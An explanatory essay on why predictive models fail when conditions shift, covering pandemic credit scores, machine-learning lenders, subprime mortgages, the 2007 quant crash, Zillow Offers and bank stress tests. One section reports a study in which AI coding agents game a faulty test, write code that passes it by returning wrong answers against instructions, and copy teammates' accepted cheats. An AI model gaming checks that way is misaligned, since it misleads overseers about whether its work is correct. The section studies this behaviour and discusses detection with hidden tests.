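Lenders that build scoring models or forecast losses have had to decide whether to keep data from 2020 and 2021. In *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, Breeden (2025), who works at a credit-modelling firm, tested a simple model on mortgages. Its Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk from 0 (guesswork) to 1 (perfect order), was about 0.6 before the pandemic, 0.46 in 2020–21 and 0.54 in 2022–23. Ranking therefore suffered too, at least for mortgages. Leaving out the relief years does not restore calibration either, because a model fitted to 2018 and 2019 would treat a score of 660 in 2022 as equivalent to a 660 from before scores rose.

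### Did lenders act on the higher scores?

At first, credit scores mostly no longer measured risk. Goodman and colleagues found that among credit applicants with scores in the bottom quarter, the share who opened a new account fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low through 2020. Lenders knew that times were unusual and lent cautiously.

Student loans provide the clearest evidence that lenders responded later. The government paused payments on federal student loans from March 2020 to September 2023 and erased the record of past defaults on them. In *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access*, Cooper and Haddix (2025) studied borrowers aged 25 to 40. Credit scores quickly rose by an average of 33 points for those with an erased default and by 14 points for other student borrowers. Among people with good scores before the pandemic, those with an erased default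 had their card limits grow by about $2,300 more by mid-2023. Their card balances rose as well, but the study did not examine whether borrowers repaid the extra debt.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, compared credit cards by year of issue in *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* (2024). About 8% of cards issued in 2016 had become seriously delinquent (at least 90 days late) after four years, while cards issued in 2022 reached 8% in less than two. The CFPB then converted each new cardholder's credit score into a rank among all consumers. The average rank was about 50 out of 100 from 2014 to 2019 but fell to 42 in 2021. When the CFPB reweighted recent cards to match the mix of ranks from 2016 to 2019, the difference in delinquency almost disappeared.

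This is good evidence that scores still ranked borrowers by risk but were no longer calibrated. A borrower's rank in 2022 predicted about as much trouble as the same rank had before the pandemic, but came with a higher score. The evidence does not show that lenders were fooled. Compared with 2019, the average score of new cardholders fell by about 10 points in 2020 and fell again in 2021, while the average for all consumers rose by 10 points. At least half of the drop in new cardholders' relative standing therefore came from lower scores, which lenders could see in their own records.

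The CFPB leaves open whether lenders miscalculated or wanted the extra risk. It suspects that many were unaware of it, partly because banks reported tighter standards in a Federal Reserve survey in 2020, just as new cardholders' ranks were falling. But in *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?*, Stavins (2025) of the Boston Fed says the same survey showed easier standards in 2020. Both agree that banks reported easing in 2021, so part of the extra risk was probably deliberate.

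Stavins used records from large banks that hold about three-quarters of US bank card balances. Nearly 6% of accounts opened in 2022 were delinquent a year later, compared with just over 4% of those opened in 2019. The scores of the riskier new customers dipped in 2021 and 2022 but passed their old peak in October 2023, and Stavins concludes that the loosening of lending standards was temporary. Because scores in general had risen, new customers with the old scores may still have been riskier than before, although Stavins notes that most of the general rise was over by 2022.

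In *The Role of Credit Scores*, a St. Louis Fed essay, Sánchez and Mori (2023) followed people whose scores had risen from below 600 to above it. Relative to borrowers in general, those whose scores rose during the pandemic later fell behind on their credit cards more often than those whose scores rose in earlier years. This suggests that the pandemic group was less financially secure than their scores implied. Sánchez and Mori call the evidence "suggestive", and high inflation might have hurt this group more than others.

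Missed student loan payments stayed out of credit scores for much longer. Liberty Street Economics (2025) estimated in March that more than nine million student borrowers faced large drops in their scores once late payments began appearing on credit reports again. According to CBS News, about 2.4 million of the first borrowers newly reported as delinquent had previously scored above 620, high enough to qualify for new car loans, credit cards and mortgages. A lender that approved one of them in 2024 could not have learned about the missed student loan payments from the score.

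### Car prices and other causes

For car loans there is a strong rival explanation. Average car prices rose by about 30% between January 2020 and September 2022, and the average monthly payment on a new loan went from $470 to about $600 by January 2023. Adams, Bord and Sannoh (2024), in *Rising Auto Loan Delinquencies and High Monthly Payments*, estimated how much this mattered by comparing borrowers with similar credit scores. A payment 1% higher went with a 0.029-point higher chance of falling at least 30 days behind within two years. Payments in their sample rose by about 25% from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022, which gives

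25 × 0.029 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The chance of falling behind rose from 6.32% to 8.08% over the same period, so higher payments can account for about 40% of the 1.76 percentage point increase.

Inflated scores do not explain all of the remaining 60%, because lenders also became less strict, rejecting 5% of applicants in 2021–22, down from 7% in 2018–19, and finance companies with riskier customers took business from banks. The causes also overlap. If a lender approved a larger loan because the applicant's score had risen, the resulting default would count towards the 40%, even though the inflated score contributed to it. The estimate is also a correlation, and people who stretch to buy an expensive car may differ from other buyers in ways that don't appear in a credit report.

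Breeden found that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than earlier ones within the same score band. Breeden attributes this to the sudden change in interest rates, which altered who applied for loans, although inflated scores would also produce this pattern. The same thing happened with mortgages made from 2006 to 2008, long before pandemic relief.

If inflated scores were the main problem, loan performance should have improved as scores returned to normal. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rise in scores began to reverse gradually after mid-2021 and that card delinquencies had levelled off by 2025. Recent car loans were still performing worse than pre-pandemic ones, which the paper attributes to persistently high car prices. The comparison favours the car-price explanation for car loans, but not decisively,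 because scores had reversed only gradually.

Delinquency rates are also an imperfect guide to how many borrowers are getting into trouble. The share of car loans at least 60 days late reached 1.68% in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since 2008. *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 62% of the car loans then in default were made from 2021 to 2023. But the rate at which subprime borrowers first fell behind had been fairly stable since late 2022. Total delinquencies kept growing mainly because loans stayed delinquent for longer before the lender wrote them off or repossessed the car. Cheney and colleagues suspect that lenders were granting more extensions, which move missed payments to the end of the loan. An extension can make a loan current again for a while, so lenders may have continued forbearance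 privately after public forbearance ended.

These studies measure late payments rather than lenders' losses. A card issuer that charges 25% interest can make money on a group of customers even if 8% of them stop paying. Nobody in this literature has worked out how much lenders lost because they trusted inflated scores.

### Lenders that used machine learning

A model that uses hundreds of facts about a borrower might have estimated risk accurately even when the borrower's credit score was inflated. There is better evidence that such models ranked borrowers well than that they predicted the right number of defaults.

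Philadelphia Fed economist Julapa Jagtiani found that the rating system of LendingClub, a large online lender, predicted default better than traditional measures of credit risk and continued to perform well during the pandemic. But when the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, more than a third said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The survey also covered models not used for lending, and it came too early to cover loans made after 2020.

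Upstart is a US company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks and investors. In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, its chief executive, Girouard (2022), reported default rates for almost two million Upstart loans made from 2018 to 2021. Among people with similar credit scores, those the model graded as riskier defaulted more often. Girouard said the model separated good borrowers from bad ones five times as precisely as a FICO score.

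The level of defaults was harder to predict. Girouard attributed a large increase in them to the end of stimulus in late 2021, and wrote that no one could realistically expect the model to foresee such policy changes. The safer loans, which banks kept, were on course to meet or beat their target returns in every quarterly vintage. Upstart expected the riskier loans, which institutional investors had bought, to beat their targets in 12 vintages and fall short in five. Some lenders and investors cut back or stopped funding loans, and Upstart forecast that its revenue would fall 25% in one quarter.

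In March 2022 an outside analyst quoted by S&P Global (2022) wrote that Upstart's 2021 securitizations were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020. In a *securitization*, a company sells notes that are repaid from a pool of loans. Two of the late-2021 deals have since repaid all their notes, according to April and May 2026 reports from KBRA (2026), a credit-rating agency. The notes usually have a cushion that absorbs the first losses, so full repayment shows that losses did not exceed the cushion. The loans may still have defaulted more often than Upstart predicted.

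Upstart has since worked on calibration separately from ranking. Its 2023 annual letter, Upstart (2024), describes a new index meant to help its models adjust to economic conditions. The company reports in Upstart (2026) that eight recent quarterly vintages returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US Treasuries, and that the weakest returned 6.23 points more. Lenders made those loans after the relief had ended, so the returns cannot show how well the new tools would work after another sudden change in policy.

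## Can optimizers bring about the shift that defeats them?

Optimizers can cause some shifts themselves. When many lenders, funds or AI agents act on the same relationship, they can change it, so data gathered earlier no longer describes current conditions. The shift of 2020, by contrast, came from outside the lenders' models, since lenders did not cause the pandemic or the rescue that followed.

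Goodhart's law began in 1975, when Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. In Britain, the relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held had looked stable, but it broke down in the early 1970s, when the authorities began to rely on it.

A year later the American economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason, now known as the *Lucas critique*. A model fitted to past behaviour captures what people chose to do under the policies of the time. When the policies change, people choose differently and the fitted weights no longer apply. Suppose a tax office finds that expense claims under $500 are almost always honest, so it stops checking them. The finding came from years when the office did check them, and without those checks dishonest claimants will soon start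 filing false claims just under $500.

### Mortgages made for sale

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) applied the critique to US subprime mortgages in *The failure of models that predict failure*. (This is Uday Rajan, not Raghuram Rajan, who spoke at Jackson Hole.) The figures below are from Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), an earlier version with the same title. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime mortgages to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

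A lender can use two kinds of information about a borrower. *Hard* information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, is easy to pass on and verify. *Soft* information is what a loan officer might learn from an interview, such as that the borrower's job is shaky or that the appraiser has inflated the house's value. A lender that keeps the loan has a reason to pay for the interview. If the lender sells the loan, the price depends only on the hard information, so the lender gains nothing by paying for the interview.

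Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default and the other 20 have a 40% chance, which an interview would reveal. A lender that interviews everyone lends only to the 80, and its record shows a 5% default rate at that score. A lender that stops interviewing lends to all 100, and the default rate becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

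A model fitted to the old loans still predicts 5%, because no variable in it has changed.

Interest rates suggest that lenders came to rely on hard information. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans, but by 2006 they explained almost 50%. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, and by 2.5% a year for higher scores.

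Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The table shows the shortfall for the next two years, along with two attempts to reduce it.

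| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier loans | Refitted, with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

Even the refitted versions used information that a real forecaster would not have had. The last column uses house prices from after the loan was made, and the two-year results for 2005 loans were not complete until 2007.

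Falling house prices explain much of the error for 2005 and 2006, but they can't explain the underprediction for 2001 to 2004, because prices rose over the two years after those loans were made. From 2003 on, the errors were also larger for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets, for whom an interview would have added the most information. As a check, the researchers used early loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales of loans to investors grew rapidly, and the average error was close to zero.

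This lending case is closer evidence than COVID-19 that good metrics can hide a growing exposure. Defaults were far above the forecast, which is the dangerous direction, and much of the cause seems to have been inside the lending system. A lender that dropped its interviews saved money without lowering the scores investors saw. The average score in the sample rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006. Some warning signs were visible, since the share of loans without full documentation rose from about 25% to 45%. The lenders who changed the relation between scores and defaults did not always bear the losses, because investors had bought most of the loans.

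The explanation is disputed. The data do not show how many loans each lender sold, so the argument relies on a market-wide trend, and other things changed over the same years. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, studied millions of mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including many that were not subprime. Both traditional and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data, even after 2008, when sales to private investors of mortgages without government-backed guarantees had almost stopped. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in the relationship between borrowers' initial characteristics and later events, such as a fall in the house's price.

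Default models can therefore fail without any change in lenders' incentives, so the failure alone is weak evidence for Rajan and colleagues' account. Their case depends on more specific evidence, such as interest rates. If cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, rates at a given credit score should have spread out, but they converged.

### Refitting a model that changes its own data

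Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for cases in which using a model changes the data it will meet. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from using a model with settings θ. The loss that matters is

E[loss(z, θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on cases that arose under some earlier model. Developers can refit the model as new data arrive. If people react mildly enough to changes in the model, repeated refitting can settle on a *stable* model, one that best fits the data that arise while it is in use.

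The outcome can be bad even when the model is stable. In the invented example, a model that predicts a 12% default rate would be exactly right about borrowers whom nobody interviews. Investors would pay less for the loans, but they still couldn't tell which lenders had interviewed borrowers, so no lender would have a reason to resume interviews.

### Crowded trades in August 2007

Optimizers can also change the conditions they face by resembling one another. In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds had record losses. These were *quantitative* funds, which choose investments with statistical models. Most of the worst-hit funds were *market-neutral*, meaning they balanced the shares they owned with bets that other shares would fall, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

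*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that quant funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of even one such move is at most 1 in 625, so the risk models were almost certainly using the wrong distribution.

In Khandani and Lo's explanation, someone first had to sell one or more large portfolios quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Funds with similar models owned the same shares as the seller and had bet against the same others. As the seller closed its positions, the shares these funds owned fell and those they had bet against rose. Many of the funds cut their own positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further in the same direction. On Friday, August 10, much of the price movement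 reversed, and the funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

Competition had already made the funds more fragile. Suppose a strategy earns 4% a year, and a fund borrows enough to hold $2 of positions for every $1 from its investors. Ignoring interest, the investors earn 8%. If copycats then push the strategy's return down to 1%, the fund must hold $8 of positions per $1 to keep paying 8%. The reported return hasn't changed, but a 5% loss on the positions would now cost the investors 40% of their money instead of 10%.

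The funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo relied on indirect evidence. They simulated a simple market-neutral strategy that buys yesterday's worst-performing shares and bets against the best. The strategy showed no stress in August 1998, when several bond-trading funds got into serious trouble, but its performance worsened year by year until the large losses of August 2007. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that the selling had begun in July, and concluded that some traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back starting on August 8, which made prices easier to move.

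They call these hypotheses tentative. In 2007 they assumed that some of the people involved already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they thought even those people might not have known about the wider situation. A fund could know all its own positions without knowing how many others held them.

The lasting change was the crowding, which had slowly tied together funds that used to be more independent. The price moves themselves were not a regime shift, since prices largely recovered within days. The crowding was latent because a fund's own returns showed little sign of it until somebody had to sell.

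### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin (2002) described this mechanism five years earlier in *Endogenous Risk*. They define endogenous risk as risk from shocks that arise and grow within a system, as opposed to shocks from outside, such as earthquakes. It appears when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on June 10, 2000 and began to sway violently within moments. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step. The pushes from a thousand people walking at random should cancel out, and the chance of them all falling into step by luck is close to zero. But when a gust moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their footing at the same moment, which moves the bridge more and makes them adjust again. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly with each extra walker up to 156, then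 much faster. The bridge stayed closed for over 18 months.

A simple calculation shows why a market can have a similar threshold. Suppose every 1% fall in price leads funds to sell enough to lower the price by a further k%. A shock of 1% then grows to

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) percent

With k at 0.2, the total fall is 1.25%. If four times as much money follows the same selling rule and k rises to 0.8, the fall is 5%, and at 0.95 it is 20%. Once k reaches 1, prices keep falling until the sellers run out or other buyers step in. Price data from the years when k was 0.2 would show little sign of these larger falls.

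Selling rules meant to reduce tail risk can cause such a spiral. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, funds with about $100 billion, or 3% of the market's value, used *portfolio insurance*. They sold shares as prices fell, to get roughly the same result as owning a put option. The market dropped by about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under their models, the funds should have sold $12 billion of shares over those days, but they sold only about $4 billion, so they started Monday, October 19 with a large backlog to sell. The rule would have protected a single small fund, but it failed when many funds needed buyers at once.

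Danielsson and Shin also argue that heavy borrowing makes moderate losses unlikely, because either nobody has to sell or nearly everyone does. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in under two days, as funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets tried to close the same carry trade.

They compare the usual approach to risk with roulette, where a gambler can work out the odds from past spins because no bet affects the wheel. Markets can be more like poker, where bets do affect the outcome. The roulette view does little harm when traders hold diverse positions, which is most of the time, so it is easy to mistake for a complete account. A later model, in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), describes risk as a fixed point, where traders act on the risk they perceive and, in equilibrium, their actions produce exactly that much risk. This resembles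 a stable model in performative prediction, which also matches the conditions its own use creates.

### Zillow Offers

The US property website Zillow is a less clear case. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. On November 2, 2021, it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

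The Zestimate is Zillow's automated public estimate of a home's value. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes, so half the homes in each group had larger errors. The model that set Zillow's offers may have been more or less accurate than the Zestimate.

Even an accurate model can lose money when it makes offers, because owners know things about their homes that the model does not include. This is *adverse selection*. Suppose half of a company's offers are 7% too high and half are 7% too low, so that the average error is zero. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three-quarters of the homes it buys are overpriced, and it overpays on average by

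0.75 × 7% − 0.25 × 7% = 3.5%

On a $400,000 home, that is $14,000. A test on all homes would not reveal the problem, because making the offers creates the biased sample.

It is unknown how much adverse selection hurt Zillow, and Zillow Group (2021) did not mention it when announcing the closure. The company wrote down its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down was about $31,000 per home bought that quarter.

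Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the closure of its home-buying business on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The company had to predict prices more than six months ahead and would have needed a lot of capital to expand (ZDNet, *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*). But when Zillow paused its buying a few weeks earlier, it cited a renovation backlog and limited capacity (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). Both explanations could be true, since the longer a home waits for renovation, the further ahead Zillow has to forecast its price.

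Zillow Group also reported smaller fourth-quarter losses on its stock of homes than it had expected. Barton told investors in February that homes were selling faster and at better prices than projected (RISMedia, 2022). The write-down was a forecast, and like the banks' allowances in 2020, it seems to have been too cautious.

Zillow Offers also did not have years of good results behind it. The segment that contained it lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, well before the closure. The case illustrates how acting on a model can bias the sample of cases it encounters, but it is weak evidence of a disaster hidden by a long successful record.

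### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Groups of AI agents can create new conditions for one another much faster than lenders or funds can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

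Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

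Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked in rounds and shared a record of their earlier submissions. An automated check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

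| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for Luna is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, largely because of one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid added that sentence to the instructions of single agents, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A test of single agents could therefore have caught part of the problem, but only if it had used the team's instructions.

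Cheating that spreads by copying is hard to find by testing agents one at a time, because an agent working alone has no teammates' accepted work to copy. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If the check accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, most of them may cheat in the next round, even though the model hasn't changed and its developer had measured a cheating rate of only 7%.

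Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. With the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

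Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments didn't test whether invoice agents with a shared log would copy another agent that skipped the bank-detail check, though that is a reasonable worry. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking may depend on the setting, since another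 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The habit carried over to new work only in some conditions. When agents started a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

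## How do bank stress tests look for losses that the record does not contain?

A *stress test* calculates what a bank would lose under a specified severe scenario, whatever that scenario's probability. Supervisors can estimate what a 30% fall in house prices would cost a bank with a given set of loans without knowing how often such falls happen, and before any loss appears in the bank's results. But they still depend on the past, because they use a model fitted to earlier data to turn the scenario into losses.

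### From a scenario to a capital ratio

The tester first chooses a scenario, which is a path for unemployment, property prices, interest rates and other conditions over the next two or three years. The projected loss on each group of loans is then

loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

*Loss given default* is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover, for example after selling a repossessed house. *Exposure at default* is the amount borrowers owe when they stop paying. It can exceed today's balance, because people in trouble often use up their remaining credit before they default.

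The table shows an invented bank in a severe recession. Its card customers owe $10 billion today, and the figures include any extra borrowing before default.

| Loans | Exposure at default | Probability of default | Loss given default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $50bn | 6% | 30% | $0.9bn |
| Commercial property | $20bn | 20% | 40% | $1.6bn |
| Credit cards | $12.5bn | 20% | 80% | $2.0bn |
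| Total | $82.5bn | | | $4.5bn |

The bank would also earn $2.5 billion over the period before counting these losses. Its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would therefore fall from $6 billion to $4 billion, ignoring tax and dividends. Supervisors divide capital by *risk-weighted assets*, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. If that total is $60 billion, the bank's capital ratio falls from 10% to 6.7%. The US minimum for the strictest type of capital, common equity tier 1, is 4.5%, so the bank passes with $1.3 billion to spare.

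The result can also affect how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that since 2020 each large bank has needed a buffer above the minimum. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, or 2.5 percentage points if that is larger.

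### The Federal Reserve's 2026 test

In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks, and a severe global recession follows. US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Interest rates on government debt also fall, with the ten-year yield at 2.3%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock, and those with large trading or custody businesses face the failure of their biggest trading partner. The Federal Reserve emphasizes that the scenario is not a forecast.

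Barr says the peak unemployment rate in these scenarios is never below 10%. The lower unemployment is at the start, the more it has to rise, so a strong economy makes the scenario harsher. The 10% minimum is meant to offset the way good times make borrowers look safer than they are.

In results published in June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks would lose $708 billion over nine quarters, including $203 billion on credit cards. In the projection, their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, and every bank stayed above 4.5%. The combined figure obscures large differences between banks, as the results for three of them show.

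| Bank | Loan losses, share of balances | Revenue before losses | Provisions for loan losses | Capital ratio at start | Lowest capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | 20.7% | $25.5bn | $16.7bn | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| First Citizens | 8.6% | $6.5bn | $14.5bn | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| Charles Schwab | 0.7% | $17.4bn | $1.7bn | 30.4% | 32.2% |

Synchrony, which lends heavily through credit cards, loses a fifth of its loans, but its capital ratio barely changes because its projected revenue is so high. First Citizens has a much lower loss rate but ends with the lowest ratio of all 32 banks.

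The results therefore depend on the revenue forecast as well as the loss forecast. Across all the banks, projected revenue was $719 billion, almost exactly enough to cover the losses and additions to loan-loss allowances. If revenue were 10% lower, the banks would have $72 billion less before tax. That equals about 0.6 percentage points of their combined capital ratio, which is small compared with their 6.7-point margin over the minimum. But the Federal Reserve says that, in its current models, strong recent interest income raises projected income in a recession. A good year can therefore make the next test easier, which works against the effort to make scenarios harsher in good times.

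The 2026 results have not changed the banks' buffers, because the Federal Reserve decided in February to keep the existing ones until 2027 while it considers public comments on its models.

### Sensitivity tests, reverse tests and system-wide exercises

A scenario test is useful when supervisors know which event they fear but not what it would cost. Other tests address different gaps in their knowledge.

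A *sensitivity test* changes one uncertain input at a time to measure how much the result depends on it. Suppose the invented bank doubts its figures for commercial property. Raising the probability of default from 20% to 30% adds $0.8 billion of losses, and so does raising the loss given default from 40% to 60%. The bank has $1.3 billion to spare, so it passes either way. But if both numbers rise, the extra loss is $2 billion and the bank fails. Falling property prices would probably raise both, so a sensitivity test can't replace a full scenario.

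A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. Supervisors can use one when they don't know which event to fear. The invented bank starts with $3.3 billion more capital than the minimum. A deeper recession could use that up, but so could a rise in interest rates. Suppose the bank also holds $22 billion of long-dated government bonds, which lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. A three-point rise would reduce their value by 15%, or $3.3 billion. If depositors then withdrew their money and forced the bank to sell the bonds, its capital would fall to the minimum without a single borrower defaulting. The recession scenario would not reveal this if it included falling interest rates, because the bonds would gain value.

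After several US banks failed in 2023, Barr proposed adding reverse tests to the Federal Reserve's programme, as Quartz reported. A reverse test is still limited to the conditions in the model. If the model has no interest rates, the search can't find a failure caused by them.

*System-wide exercises* help when a firm does not know how other firms would react to a shock. In the Bank of England's exercise, which ended in 2024, about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, described what they would do in the same market shock. The Bank combined their answers and used them in a second round. It found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not plan to make. No firm could have discovered this by testing only itself, just as no quantitative fund in August 2007 could tell from its own positions how many others held the same trades. However, firms may act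 differently in a real panic from how they said they would.

### Why the 2009 test restored confidence

In early 2009 investors did not know how much US banks would lose on mortgages, and many banks could not give a credible estimate. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve tested 19 of the largest financial institutions against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected. They told ten of the institutions to raise a total of $75 billion, and published each one's results. Barr, who was then at the Treasury, says that bank shares recovered after the announcement and that nine of the ten found private money within six months.

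Supervisors had examined the banks' data and assumptions, so the test gave investors information they could not get themselves. The government also promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) describes this promise as critical to the test's success. Without it, publishing a list of weak banks might have started runs on them.

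The test doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government was also guaranteeing bank funding and the Federal Reserve was supporting the wider economy. Choosing a scenario was also easier than usual, since housing had already collapsed and it was clear which exposure to examine. The 2009 test is good evidence that a stress test can credibly measure a loss people already fear, but it provides little evidence about whether one can find a loss that nobody is looking for.

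### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier US test had failed at that harder task. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, and in mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. From 2002, their regulator required each to hold enough capital to survive ten years of falling house prices and large changes in interest rates. Prominent economists concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

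The regulator had fitted its model to mortgages made from 1979 to 1997 and never refitted it. To find out how much this mattered, Frame and colleagues gave the model the house prices and interest rates that later occurred. They focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. For the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of these mortgages would default over two years, but about 2% did. The model had been given the true economic conditions, so the scenario could not have caused this error.

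One relationship in the model had changed greatly. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

Frame and colleagues then reran the regulator's scenario with better models. By law, the companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed, whatever the test result. The table shows when each model would first have required more than this minimum.

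| Model | First quarter above 0.45% | Capital required at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never refitted | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

Refitting cut the forecast errors during the housing bust by about half because the newer data included rising defaults. After the 2020 rescue, refitting could instead make a model less cautious, as the auto loan models showed. Among the extra variables, local unemployment and local house prices made the most difference. Credit scores and missing paperwork added little, perhaps because the companies' lending standards had slipped only modestly.

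The scenario was also too mild. The regulator had copied the path of house prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, when prices fell 11% from peak to trough. National prices fell 18% after 2006. In the copied path, prices also rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are especially likely to default. With the extra variables and the actual path of house prices, the required capital would have passed 0.45% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

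Frame and colleagues think a stress scenario that proves too mild is not necessarily a bad one, because requiring banks to hold enough capital to survive anything could cost more than the failures it prevents.

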